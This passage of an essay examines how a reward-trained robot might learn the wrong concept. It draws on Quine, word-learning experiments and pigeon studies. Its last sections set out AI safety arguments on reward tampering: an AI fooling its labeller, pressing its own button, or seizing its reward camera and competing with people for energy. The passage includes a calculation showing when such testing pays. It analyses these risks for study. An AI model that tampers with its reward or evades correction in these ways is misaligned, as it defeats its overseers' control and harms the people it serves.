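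*f*(*a*) is in *f*(*F*) exactly when *a* is in *F*

because *f* never gives two objects the same stand-in. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so no pattern of agreement and disagreement could reveal which interpretation is the right one.

The lecture handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019) gives a more extreme example, in which the rest of the world stands in for each thing. "Harry" then refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to whatever is left of the world when a tall thing is removed. "Harry is tall" is true under this interpretation if it was true before.

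The proof is easy because it assumes that an interpretation only has to get the truth of sentences right. If a word must also refer to something that causes people to use it, a cup is a poor candidate for "Bob". This requirement does much less to rule out the rivals for "gavagai". As Williams points out, rabbit stages and rabbit parts are where we expect to find rabbits, so anyone in causal contact with a rabbit is usually in contact with them too.

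We can reinterpret a robot's variables in the same way, so that they refer to stand-ins, without changing any of its weights, forecasts or actions. Rane and colleagues want people and machines to share a conceptual structure, and they discuss methods that compare the geometry of two systems' internal representations. A close match could be good evidence that a variable in the robot plays the same role as our concept of Alice. But swapping the objects they refer to doesn't change the geometry, so a match can't show that either the variable or the concept refers to Alice.

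### Reward in place of "yes"

A learner with a reward is in a position like the linguist's, because the robot's reward record amounts to a list of situations marked yes or no. Quine thought that children learn their first words from rewards too, an account he took largely from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A baby happens to babble "Mama" as its mother's face comes near and a breeze is blowing, and the delighted mother rewards it. The reward makes the baby more likely to say "Mama" when it sees the face and also when it feels a breeze. Saying "Mama" in later breezes brings no reward, so that habit fades, just as the fork in the cake example would lose its value on an occasion without cake. But the baby never sees its mother without seeing a stage of her, so no later occasion can separate the two.

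The robot's position also differs from the linguist's. We normally suppose that the speaker means something by "gavagai" and that the linguist is trying to find out what. The detector doesn't mean anything by a reward, so if one robot comes to value Alice and another comes to value smiles, neither has mistranslated the detector.

The robot also can't query the detector about whether this is the same Alice as yesterday. Quine says children show they can use a word for separate things only when they can also handle expressions such as "same apple", "another apple" and "these apples". Before that, "apple" may just be something they say when there is apple around. The rewards are similarly limited, because they contain nothing like "same" or "another". If anything makes the robot's concept one of Alice rather than her stages, it must be in the world-model, which has to recognise her as one person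 when she leaves the kitchen and comes back in a coat. A follower of Quine could still say that the world-model keeps track of which stages belong to the same person.

### Three rabbit farms

An agent also uses a value, unlike a word, to choose between plans. Suppose an agent wants there to be as many gavagais as possible and can pay for one of three farms. All the rabbits on each farm are alive at the start, and none breed. We count each day of a rabbit's life as one stage and each gram of its body as one part.

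| Farm | Rabbits | Lifespan of each | Weight of each | Rabbit stages | Rabbit parts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop | 10 | 1 year | 1 kg | 3,650 | 10,000 |
| Riverside | 3 | 8 years | 2 kg | 8,760 | 6,000 |
| Woodland | 4 | 2 years | 5 kg | 2,920 | 20,000 |

An agent that maximises the number of rabbits will choose Hilltop. One that maximises rabbit stages will choose Riverside, with its few long-lived animals, and one that maximises rabbit parts will choose Woodland. If the agent only wants the fusion of all rabbits to exist, or wants rabbithood to have at least one instance, any of the farms will do, because a single rabbit is enough.

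Like the speaker's answers, the agent's choice of Hilltop doesn't tell us whether the agent is "really" thinking of rabbits. The agent may be maximising rabbits, or it may be maximising rabbit stages but counting all the stages of one animal as one. These two descriptions predict the same choice at every possible farm. Quine's rival translations come with changes elsewhere in the language, and here the change would be in how the agent counts. The choice does show that the agent doesn't count each day of a rabbit's life separately, which is what a farmer would need to know.

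Replacing "rabbit" with "rabbit stage" changes what an agent does unless we also adjust its way of counting to compensate. A proxy function adjusts everything at once, so it never changes what anyone does. People worried about how a machine will behave can ignore rival interpretations that make no difference to its behavior. But they can't ignore how it counts, and they couldn't learn that from a reward record in which there was only ever one rabbit at a time, for the same length of time.

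Rewards can reveal more about counting than a speaker's answers can, because rewards add up, whereas a speaker who answered "yes" fifty times in five seconds would tell the linguist nothing new. Suppose that the robot's camera takes ten images a second, that the detector checks each one, and that the designers train the robot to get the highest total reward. If Alice smiles once for five seconds, the robot receives 50. If she smiles four times for a second each, it receives 40. A robot that valued the number of smiles would prefer the four short ones, even though they earn less reward. The training therefore favours a robot that values smile stages, which would rather keep Alice smiling without a break than make her smile often.

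### How children manage

Children learn about 60,000 words by the age of 18, according to a figure cited in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014), and they don't seem to have trouble working out that "rabbit" refers to rabbits and not to stages of rabbits. Psychologists have proposed several biases that narrow down what a new word could mean. Children tend to assume that a new word refers to a whole object and not to a part of it, and that it doesn't mean the same as a word they already know (mutual exclusivity). They often extend a new noun to things of the same shape, and they pay attention to what the speaker is looking at.

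The whole-object bias would not have surprised Quine, who thought that children must find some things more alike than others before they learn any words. Otherwise, rewarding a child a dozen times for saying "red" at red things would not make the child any more likely to say it at the next red thing than at a blue one. He also expected linguists to translate a short, common word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", but he regarded this as a sensible working rule, not a discovery about the speakers. The bias explains why children choose rabbits and, if their parents share it, why the two generations understand each other. Someone who agrees with Quine can accept both explanations and still deny that there was a fact about reference for the children to get right.

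How strong do the biases have to be? Many psychologists have supposed that infinitely many possible meanings would make it impossible to learn a word unless biases removed nearly all of them. Blythe and colleagues prove that this is wrong. In their model, a set of possible meanings comes to the learner's mind each time they hear the word, and the learner keeps only those that have come to mind every time. The true meaning always comes to mind. Every other meaning has some chance of not doing so, and this chance is higher for less plausible meanings. In their main example, the wrong meaning ranked *m* comes to mind with probability

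*a*ₘ = *c* × *m*^(−γ)

where *c* is 0.99 and γ is 0.01. This is a very weak ranking. The most plausible wrong meaning comes to mind 99 percent of the time, and the millionth still does so 86 percent of the time. On average, infinitely many wrong meanings come to mind on each occasion.

A wrong meaning survives *t* occasions with probability *a*ₘ^*t*, and the expected number of survivors is the sum of these probabilities:

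*c*^*t* × (1 + 2^(−γ*t*) + 3^(−γ*t*) + …)

The sum is infinite at first. It becomes finite once *t* is greater than 1/γ, which here is 100 occasions, and it then falls towards zero. Before long, the only wrong meaning that matters is the most plausible one, which survives with probability *c*^*t*. For the chance of failure to fall to some small number ε, the learner needs about

*t* = ln ε / ln *c*

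occasions. For a 1 percent chance of failure, that is around 460. This is a lot of rabbits, but it's a finite number.

If the probabilities fall only with the logarithm of a meaning's rank, the ranking is too weak for a learner to sort out an infinite set of meanings in finite time, although in one example this problem would not appear until there were at least 10¹⁸ meanings. But the learner doesn't have to think of the true meaning every time. Blythe and colleagues also simulated learners who kept one guess until it failed to come to mind, then switched to whichever meaning in the current set had come up most often. These learners could succeed even when the true meaning came to mind on fewer than half the occasions, as long as no other meaning was more likely to come to mind.

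Blythe and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't answer Quine. They accept that this kind of learning can't separate two meanings that always occur together, and that the learner has to find one of them more plausible to begin with. They also point out that Quine never said there were infinitely many possible meanings; his argument needs only two that can't be told apart.

They suggest that the strange meanings may be harmless. Anyone who thinks of "undetached rabbit part" will also think of "rabbit", so once the learner rules out "rabbit", the strange meaning is ruled out too. This helps a child who is learning the word for grass while a rabbit sits on it, but not a child who is learning the word for rabbit, because "rabbit" is then the true meaning and the child never rules it out. In the model, that child drops "undetached rabbit part" only because, on some occasion, it didn't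 come to mind. But a rabbit part was there on that occasion too, so the child's failure to think of it is no evidence about what the speaker meant.

A failure to think of something matters more for the robot, because only active concepts get credit for a reward. Suppose that "Alice" is active every time she smiles and that "undetached part of Alice" is active on only half of those occasions. When "Alice" is active alone, its weight must be 1 to forecast the reward correctly. When both are active, their weights must add up to 1, so the weight on "undetached part of Alice" must be 0. The robot ends up valuing Alice and not her parts because of how its world-model works, and it has no speaker to misunderstand. "Alice" and "person" are harder to separate this way, because a robot that recognises Alice will usually also recognise that she is a person.

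## How broad the valued concept is: this person or people in general

When Alice smiles at the robot, the smile belongs to Alice, but also to a person in her laboratory, a human and a living thing. Each of these concepts covers everything the previous one does, and more. Setting aside for now whether the robot values the smile or the sensor's response to it, the question is whose smiles count. If only Alice's do, the robot will have no reason to make coffee for anyone who replaces her, but if everyone's do, it may neglect Alice to make coffee for a crowded canteen.

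Rewards that come only when Alice smiles cannot rule out broader concepts such as "human", since every case of Alice smiling is also a case of a human smiling. Rewarded cases can rule out only concepts that are too narrow. If Alice's colleague Carol smiles and a reward arrives, "Alice" no longer fits all the rewarded cases. To rule out a concept that is too broad, the robot has to encounter something that falls under it and get no reward.

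A smile can distinguish between two of the concepts if it comes from someone whom the broader one covers and the narrower one doesn't. If a smile from Carol were rewarded and one from Alice's brother Bob, who works elsewhere, were not, only "people in this laboratory" would fit both results. Frowns and empty kitchens don't help, because all four concepts predict no reward then.

Alice's robot will never meet that second case, because its detector responds to Bob's smile too. New faces can broaden what the robot values from Alice to humans in general, but no smiling human can narrow it again. Designers who wanted the robot to care about Alice in particular would need a detector that recognises individual faces. The existing detector supplies negative cases only for the broadest concepts, such as one that includes dogs, whose grins might not match its smile shape.

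### Three Dalmatians

Children learning words face the same choice between narrower and broader meanings, mostly without hearing what a word doesn't apply to. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep", which could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. The learner then hears the same word for three more Dalmatians. All three meanings are still possible, but "Dalmatian" now seems a much better guess than "dog", because if the word meant "dog", at least one of the examples would probably have been another breed.

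Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 students, who saw one or three photographs of feps and then picked out the other feps from a set of 24 photographs. For the Dalmatian, the set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in the same way. A version for 36 children aged three and four used toys. In the final experiment, the experimenter named a single toy three times or three similar toys once each, so that every child heard the word equally often.

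| Learners and examples | Chose others of the same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Chose others of the middle kind (dogs) | Chose others of the broad kind (animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of the same narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one toy named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three toys of the same narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

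Adults gave the word a broader meaning when the examples were more varied. After three different kinds of dog, they chose 91 percent of the other dogs but only 4 percent of the other animals. After three different kinds of animal, they chose 87 percent of the other animals. Children narrowed the word's meaning much more when they heard it used for three different toys than when they heard it three times for the same toy, so hearing the word three times isn't enough to narrow its meaning.

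### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain the narrowing with Bayes' rule. Before seeing any examples, the learner has a degree of belief in each possible meaning, called a *prior*. After seeing examples, it multiplies each prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of getting those examples if that meaning were right, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. Suppose a teacher picks each one at random from everything the word applies to. If the word applies to *K* things, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/*K*. For *n* independent picks, the chances multiply:

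P(examples | meaning) = 1/*K*^*n*

The likelihood is 0 if the meaning doesn't cover every example. Under the *size principle*, smaller meanings get more support among those that fit, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

We can apply it to three rewards that all came with Alice. Suppose the robot's world contains 1,000 people, ten of whom work in the laboratory, and the robot starts out 90 percent confident that everyone's smile counts. Suppose also that somebody picked the person for each occasion at random from those whose smiles count.

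| Whose smile counts | People covered | Prior | Likelihood of Alice three times | Belief after one reward | Belief after three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 1 | 1% | 1 | 50% | 99.1% |
| Anyone's in the laboratory | 10 | 9% | 1/1,000 | 45% | 0.9% |
| Any human's | 1,000 | 90% | 1/1,000,000,000 | 5% | under 0.00001% |

Three rewards are enough to overturn a strong prior, but the learner still needs a prior, because the size principle alone would stop it from generalising at all. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every set of things had the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples. A learner can extend a word to new dogs only if it already finds "dog" more plausible than "these four animals".

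Spencer and colleagues disputed the experimental result in 2011, reporting that the narrowing disappeared, and even reversed, when people saw the examples one after another instead of together. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each and traced the difference to the order of the trials. When people saw single examples first and sets of three later, the narrowing was large, at 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether or not the examples appeared together. When the sets of three came first, it vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians remembered them and didn't treat a single Dalmatian shown later as a lone example.

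Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, proposes a rival explanation in which learners gradually build a category from the examples, without comparing hypotheses from a ready-made list. The model matched people's behaviour in seven experimental conditions. So people do narrow a word's meaning when the examples are suspiciously alike, at least under some conditions, but they may not be doing anything like the calculation in the table.

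### Whoever is on duty

The size principle assumes that someone chose the examples because they fall under the concept. Nobody chose Alice that way. She is in the kitchen because she is on duty, and she would be there whether the reward depended on her smile or on anybody's. We can write the probability of the reward record as two factors:

P(record | hypothesis) = P(who turns up) × P(rewards | who turns up, hypothesis)

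The staff rota determines the first factor, so it's the same for every hypothesis. The second factor is 1 for every hypothesis that covers Alice, since they all predict a reward when she smiles. The likelihoods are therefore equal, and Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. A robot that starts out 90 percent confident in "any human" will still be 90 percent confident however many of these rewards it receives.

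People seem to notice this difference. In a companion study by Xu and Tenenbaum, an experimenter pointed out three nearly identical feps to some learners. The experimenter showed others only the first fep and asked them to find two more, offering children a sticker if they got both right. These learners cautiously chose objects that looked like the first, and the experimenter confirmed both choices. Everyone had now seen three very similar feps, but the learners who had chosen two themselves extended the word more broadly. Because they had picked those objects out of caution, their choices were no evidence about where the word stopped applying.

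The original samples included only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the study five times. The effect was statistically clear in two of the replications and in the same direction in the other three. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the effect was about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of what Xu and Tenenbaum had found in adults.

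The sticker version matches reinforcement learning more closely, because the learner acts and then finds out whether the action was right. A robot that is free to choose whom to serve may keep going back to Alice because she smiled last time. Its record then contains only Alice because of its own habits rather than the reward function.

The simple value function from the cake example doesn't make this kind of inference. It predicts the reward from the situation without modeling how likely the situation was, so however many times in a row Alice appears, the improbability of that run has no effect on what it learns.

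### What the record would need

One remedy is to add negative cases, which can rule out a meaning however the examples were chosen. Xu and Tenenbaum give a likelihood of 0 to any meaning that covers something the word doesn't apply to, so if one Dalmatian is a fep and one Labrador isn't, "fep" can't mean "dog". To supply such cases, the robot's designers would need to withhold the reward when the wrong person smiles, and the smile detector can't do that.

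The other remedy is to choose the occasions as a teacher would. The designers could draw each morning's guest at random from the people they want the robot to care about, and build the robot to assume that guests are chosen this way. If the first three guests all came from the laboratory, the likelihood would be 1/10³ under "people in this laboratory" and 1/1,000³ under "humans", a ratio of a million to one. The extra information would come from the choice of guests, since each reward would still be the same 1 that the detector always gives.

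The robot then depends on the assumption being true. If the designers build a robot that treats its record as a guest list, but then let the staff rota determine who comes, it will become 99 percent sure that only Alice matters, for no good reason. A robot that ignores the guest list avoids this mistake, but it also can't learn from careful teaching.

### Pigeons and photographs of people

Animals have learned broad categories from rewards alone. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recall a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained five pigeons to peck a key only when they saw a picture with people in it. Pecking at these pictures sometimes earned food. The experiment used more than 1,200 slides, about half with at least one person in them, and each session used around 80. The birds learned quickly and also responded correctly to pictures they hadn't seen before.

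Unlike the three years of breakfasts, this record included different people, as well as slides without people as negative cases. The people differed in age, sex, clothing, posture and distance from the camera, so no single person could explain the rewards. But the pigeons' success with new pictures doesn't show that they had a concept of a person, because photographs of people may also share colours, shapes or backgrounds.

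Researchers at the University of Vienna looked for these other cues in a 2001 study with four pigeons and 80 training photographs, half of them showing people. Two birds earned food by pecking at the photographs with people, and the other two by pecking at those without. The researchers scored how reliably the birds pecked more at rewarded pictures than at unrewarded ones, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect sorting. On new colour photographs, the two pairs scored 0.73 and 0.75. On new greyscale photographs, the first pair still scored about 0.75, but the second fell to 0.57, too low to distinguish from chance.

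The researchers then cut photographs into 256 small squares and shuffled them. Each square had 64 pixels, whereas the eyes, nose and mouth of a typical face took up about 560, so hardly any recognisable body part survived. Three of the four birds could still sort the shuffled versions of their training photographs, but only one could sort new photographs shuffled the same way. The birds had evidently memorised details of particular pictures, perhaps a patch of an unusual colour, along with whatever they had learned about people.

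In the last test, the researchers pasted people onto backgrounds from the photographs without people. The two birds that earned food for people mostly treated these composites as pictures of people, even when the person was new and the background was one they had learned not to peck at. The other two responded somewhere in between. By contrast, in an earlier experiment published in 1983, Greene added one particular person to slides that had previously gone unrewarded, and the pigeons still treated them as unrewarded. Their pecking depended mainly on the background.

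So two of the Vienna pigeons had learned something about how people look that carried over to strangers in new places. With only two birds in each group, it's hard to say why the others did worse. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce such categories to a few visual features. That would explain everything the birds did, but it is much less than knowing what a person is. The birds also had no reason to care about people, since the pictures only signaled when pecking would be rewarded. Finding out how broad their category was would require negative cases that share many of those features, such as monkeys or shop-window dummies.

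### Value on several rungs at once

The Vienna pigeons used memories of particular pictures as well as something more general, and a value function can likewise put weight on several rungs. Suppose the robot has a concept for each of the four rungs and all the weights start at zero. After enough breakfasts with Alice, each weight is 0.25. A plan that makes Alice smile activates all four concepts and scores 1. The same plan scores 0.75 for Carol, 0.5 for Bob and 0.25 for a dog.

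This robot need not value just one of the four concepts. It values Alice's smile most and everyone else's to some extent, as people often care more about a friend than a stranger but still care about the stranger. It will help Bob when it has nothing better to do, but will leave him when Alice calls.

Xu and Tenenbaum's learner can produce the same four numbers for a different reason. It calculates how likely a word is to apply to something new by adding up its degrees of belief in all the meanings that include that thing. With 25 percent belief in each rung, it would give Carol 75 percent and Bob 50 percent. These percentages express uncertainty about which one meaning the word has. The robot's score of 0.5 for Bob may just measure how strongly the thought of Bob smiling counts in its plans, without reflecting any doubt about what it values.

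More cases can make the robot's values more precise, just as they can a learner's beliefs. If Bob smiles and the robot goes over its whole record until the errors disappear, the weights on "Alice" and "people in this laboratory" fall to 0, while those on "humans" and "living things" rise to 0.5. Every human smile now scores 1, and the dog's scores 0.5. The value will stay split between "humans" and "living things" until a dog grins and the robot gets no reward.

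### Concepts that form around a goal

All of this supposes that the robot already has the concepts on the ladder when it starts receiving rewards. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, suggest that goals come before concepts. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, and a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. On this view, people form a concept such as "fire" because they want to be warm, and they come to see different things as alike because they all give warmth.

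Amir and colleagues make this precise by treating a goal as a ranking of experiences (strictly, of probability distributions over experiences), where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Experiences that are equally good for the goal belong to the same class, which they call a *telic state*. If the robot's goal is only to make the detector fire as often as possible, a breakfast where Alice smiles and an otherwise identical one where Bob smiles are in the same state, so the goal gives the robot no reason to tell them apart. The rewards would then help create a concept of someone whose smile counts, rather than select between the concepts "Alice" and "humans".

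To illustrate the idea, Amir and colleagues used data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. The wells differed in how much they delivered and how soon. For each rat, the researchers found the mix of preferences for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand well that best matched its choices. Amount and speed counted for more in the real rats' goals than in those of simulated rats that chose at random. One rat's reaction times also varied with its telic state but not consistently with how long it had been doing the task. These results show that the framework can describe what rats do, but not that the rats' goals produced their concepts. Showing that would require comparing animals that had the same experiences but different goals.

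In Byrnes's model, by contrast, the concepts come before the goals. The world-model learns by predicting sensory input, and Alice and Bob look and sound different, so the robot would need separate concepts of them even if it never received a reward. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) concede that they take the set of possible observations and actions as given, although they think goals may shape these too. If Alice's face is one of the given observations, the robot can already tell her from Bob, and the goal affects only whether it treats the difference as important.

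Even if goals shape concepts as thoroughly as Amir and colleagues propose, the problem of breadth returns in another form. A goal in their sense ranks every possible experience, including those the learner has never had, but a finite reward record covers only the experiences the learner has had. Three years of breakfasts with Alice don't settle whether a smile from Bob would be just as good, and so whether the two smiles belong to the same state.

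## How far along the causal chain: the person, the smile or the sensor

Suppose enough guests have come to breakfast for the robot to value everyone's smile equally. It could still value any link in the causal chain, from people's pleasure to the firing of its detector. On an ordinary morning, all of these happen together. But some would happen without the others if the robot made people smile without pleasing them, or held a drawing of a smile up to its camera.

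Meeting a new guest can correct a robot that values only Alice. Correcting one that values its detector is much harder, because the detector triggers the reward. In the four-feature example, whenever the smile and the detector differed, the reward followed the detector. Researchers disagree about whether a capable learner would also come to value its detector. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a learner treats reward as evidence about what its goal is, or already has a goal and keeps it.

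### The strawberry and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, describes the problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, written for the explanatory website Arbital. Some designers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To train it, one person places various objects on the pedestal and another, the labeller, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI can produce objects itself. It could fetch a strawberry, but it could also make a plastic one that fools the labeller, or build a little robot that runs over and presses the button. All three lead to a button press, which is the AI's only sign of success.

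A strawberry grows on a farm, and somebody carries it to the pedestal. The labeller sees it, decides that it is a strawberry, and presses the button. The designers want to point at the strawberry, and they use the labeller's judgement and hand to do so.

Yudkowsky argues that a clever enough learner will predict the labels better by attending to the finger that presses the button. Suppose the labeller slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs about strawberries explain this label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" covers it. That concept also covers the ordinary cases, since strawberries are among the things that get the button pressed. The concept "strawberry" doesn't account for labels caused by errors between the pedestal and the button.

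We can put this more exactly for the robot. Let *S* be whether someone smiles, *D* whether the detector fires and *R* the reward, and let H(*R* | *X*) be the uncertainty about the reward that remains once we know *X*. If smiles affect the reward only by way of the detector, then

H(*R* | *D*) ≤ H(*R* | *S*)

More generally, a later link in a chain like this one always predicts the reward at least as well as an earlier one.

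### What ten errors are worth

How much better it predicts depends on how often the links come apart. Suppose the robot has had 1,000 mornings with Alice and the detector has been wrong about her smile on ten of them. We can measure how badly a concept predicts the rewards by its total surprise. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits. A robot that expects rewards to follow smiles, with 1 percent errors, gets 6.64 bits of surprise from each of the ten errors and 0.0145 bits from each of the other 990 mornings:

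10 × 6.64 + 990 × 0.0145 ≈ 81 bits

This is 1,000 times the entropy of a 1 percent chance. "The detector fires" leaves no surprise at all.

We can extend the calculation to the other links. Suppose nine of the ten errors came from the image, because of steam on the lens or a smiling face on a cereal box, and one came from a fault in the program. Suppose also that on 30 other mornings Alice smiled out of politeness without being pleased.

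| Concept | Mornings on which it predicts the wrong reward | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is pleased | 40 | 242 bits |
| Alice smiles | 10 | 81 bits |
| The image shows a smile | 1 | 11 bits |
| The detector fires | 0 | 0 bits |

The concept the designers wanted does worst, though it might still win if it were simpler. Suppose the learner prefers short descriptions, so that each extra bit needed to describe a concept halves its starting probability. "The detector fires" then overtakes "Alice smiles" if its description is less than 81 bits longer. Its advantage from the evidence grows by about 0.08 bits every morning, so it would overcome even a 200-bit difference in about 2,500 mornings, a little under seven years. With a better detector that erred once in 1,000 mornings, this would take 48 years. If the detector never erred, the evidence would not distinguish the two concepts.

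These figures describe an ideal reasoner. If it started with even odds between "smile" and "detector", after 1,000 mornings it would favour the detector by about 2 × 10²⁴ to 1. The simple value function from the cake example shifts towards the detector far more slowly. If it starts with a weight of 0.5 on each and a learning rate of 0.1, and enough ordinary smiles come between errors for the forecasts to settle, each error reduces the smile's remaining weight by a twentieth. After ten errors the smile has a weight of about 0.30 and the detector 0.70, and it takes about 100 errors to bring the smile's weight close to zero. A robot with no concept of its detector can't make this shift, though it may shift some weight to the image.

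Ignorance of this kind may only postpone the problem. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that understands strawberries while its designers are testing it but works out the labeller's psychology only later. It would then acquire the more accurate concept when it is more powerful and harder to correct.

A capable robot also doesn't have to wait for errors. It can hold up a drawing and find that this earns a reward. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI that wants to know whether "strawberry" means strawberries or button presses could press the button itself while the pedestal is empty. The result would support the button-press reading. The designers might add a third person who cancels such labels, but the AI can learn to fool or get around that person too.

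Yudkowsky expects that if the designers forbade any concept that involves the labeller, the AI would find another way to represent it. The AI might give "strawberry" more and more complicated properties, until they described whatever fools the labeller. He doesn't regard this as hopeless. A learning algorithm could, for example, limit the complexity of "strawberry" once it had learned the concept well enough, which would exclude a longer description however many bits of surprise it saved. The designers would have to know when to impose the limit.

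Another approach is to train the AI not to interfere with its reward. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a toy experiment, untested when Yudkowsky wrote about it, in which an AI can at first get reward only by putting an apricot on a plate. Its range of actions then widens in stages, each of which adds easier ways to get the reward. In the early stages a second signal marks these as fakes, and later the experimenters switch that signal off. An AI that still put apricots on the plate would have learned something useful. But Yudkowsky points out that it might have learned only not to tamper with the reward button. If somebody else started tampering with the button, he would have more confidence in an AI whose goal was the apricot.

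### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue more generally that an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is whatever the designers were pleased about. The agent may decide that the sending of the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can show that it is wrong.

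Their main example avoids the difficulty of measuring what we care about by supposing that a magic box correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box, which Michael Cohen calls the *distal* model, or as the number in the camera's image, which he calls the *proximal* model. Both models fit every past reward. Cohen takes the terms from a philosophical problem about what thoughts represent, such as whether a frog sees a fly or a moving dot.

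The agent can test the models by slipping a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can favour the distal model over the camera, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. A result that counted against the camera could only favour something closer to the agent, such as the wire leading from it.

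In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Marcus Hutter expect the agent to then try to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. They expect it to compete with us for all available energy, because it can always use more to protect the camera a little better against asteroids, cosmic rays and people.

Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and gave cases where most of them might fail.

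| Assumption | Cohen's view of when it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would | On narrow tasks, where a fixed policy may be enough |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and knows what information is worth | In an agent he designed to break this assumption; he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that satisfy it |
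| It doesn't start out finding the distal model far more plausible | In a chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a model of the computer it runs on |
| Experiments are cheap | In an agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | If it is sealed in a room with its operator and cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
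| A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker one whenever it is possible to win | He thinks this clearly holds |

The assumptions about gaining control and beating weaker opponents are needed only to predict the catastrophe. The other four are enough to lead the agent to accept the proximal model.

An example shows why the agent would experiment. Suppose the robot gets one reward a day from Alice's smile and has 1,000 days ahead of it. If the image is all that matters, a drawing would bring it 100 rewards a day. The robot loses about one reward by trying the drawing, because it misses a smile. If *p* is the probability that the image is all that matters, trying the drawing gains the robot about *p* × 99 × 1,000 rewards on average. So it should try the drawing whenever *p* is above roughly 1 in 100,000. If it cared only about the next two days, *p* would have to be above about 1 in 200.

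One of the interviewers asked whether designers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal for this, such as a button, and the proximal model could include it, so that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He allowed that enough such additions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to find out.

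The interviewers also raised an objection associated with the researcher Alex Turner, that reward shapes agents without becoming the thing they want. If a breeder keeps the best-behaved dog of every litter, the dogs change over the generations even if none of them knows the breeder's standard. Cohen responded by imagining an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do, and an agent can interfere with anything it observes. He also found it hard to believe that a machine could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

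### The button and the wire

Byrnes thinks that it could, or at least that a very capable learner might want something other than its reward. On his account, an agent tends to want the salient things in the world that came just before reward in the past. The value function chooses the plans, so people can refuse an addictive drug. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he notes that some people in effect change their own reward function to suit what they already value, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone.

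Byrnes defended this view in an online exchange with a commenter in 2025. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall, and a wire runs from the button to the agent's reward circuit. Byrnes expects the agent to want the button pressed and to take control of it if it can. But he doesn't expect it to open the wall and short the wire, even if it knows all about buttons and has a drawer full of them. If it did short the wire, it would get a reward, its value function would change, and it would want to do it again. Until then, its value function assigns no credit to the wire, and shorting it would break the arrangement the agent cares about.

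The commenter thought this was brittle because a slightly smarter agent would attend to something slightly closer to the reward. Byrnes replied that he considers himself fairly smart and still doesn't want to take addictive drugs. He added that he had no plan for a reward function that would make such an agent safe, and only guessed that one probably exists, because some people have good values.

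The commenter suggested instead that people may refuse the drugs because evolution, which did a lot of learning before we were born, made us care about the real world. Learning from reward within one lifetime might not have been enough, and an artificial agent might need some equivalent of what evolution gave us. We can't tell from this example which explanation is right, because everyone who refuses a drug has both an evolved brain and a lifetime of rewards.

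The commenter also thought that Byrnes's account depended on the agent having just the right level of intelligence. A stupid agent would be satisfied with videos of the button, a cleverer one would want the real button, and one a bit cleverer again would want the wire behind it. The commenter asked why this process should stop at the level that suits the designers. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning will lose interest in the videos because no reward follows them. He added that knowing about the wire doesn't make the agent want it, just as knowing how a drug works doesn't make someone an addict.

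The evidence on direct stimulation of the brain fits Byrnes's account but doesn't prove it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep. They had felt the stimulation, so Byrnes would expect them to want more of it. We can't tell from the experiment whether an animal that understood what the electrode did, but had never felt it, would have sought it out.

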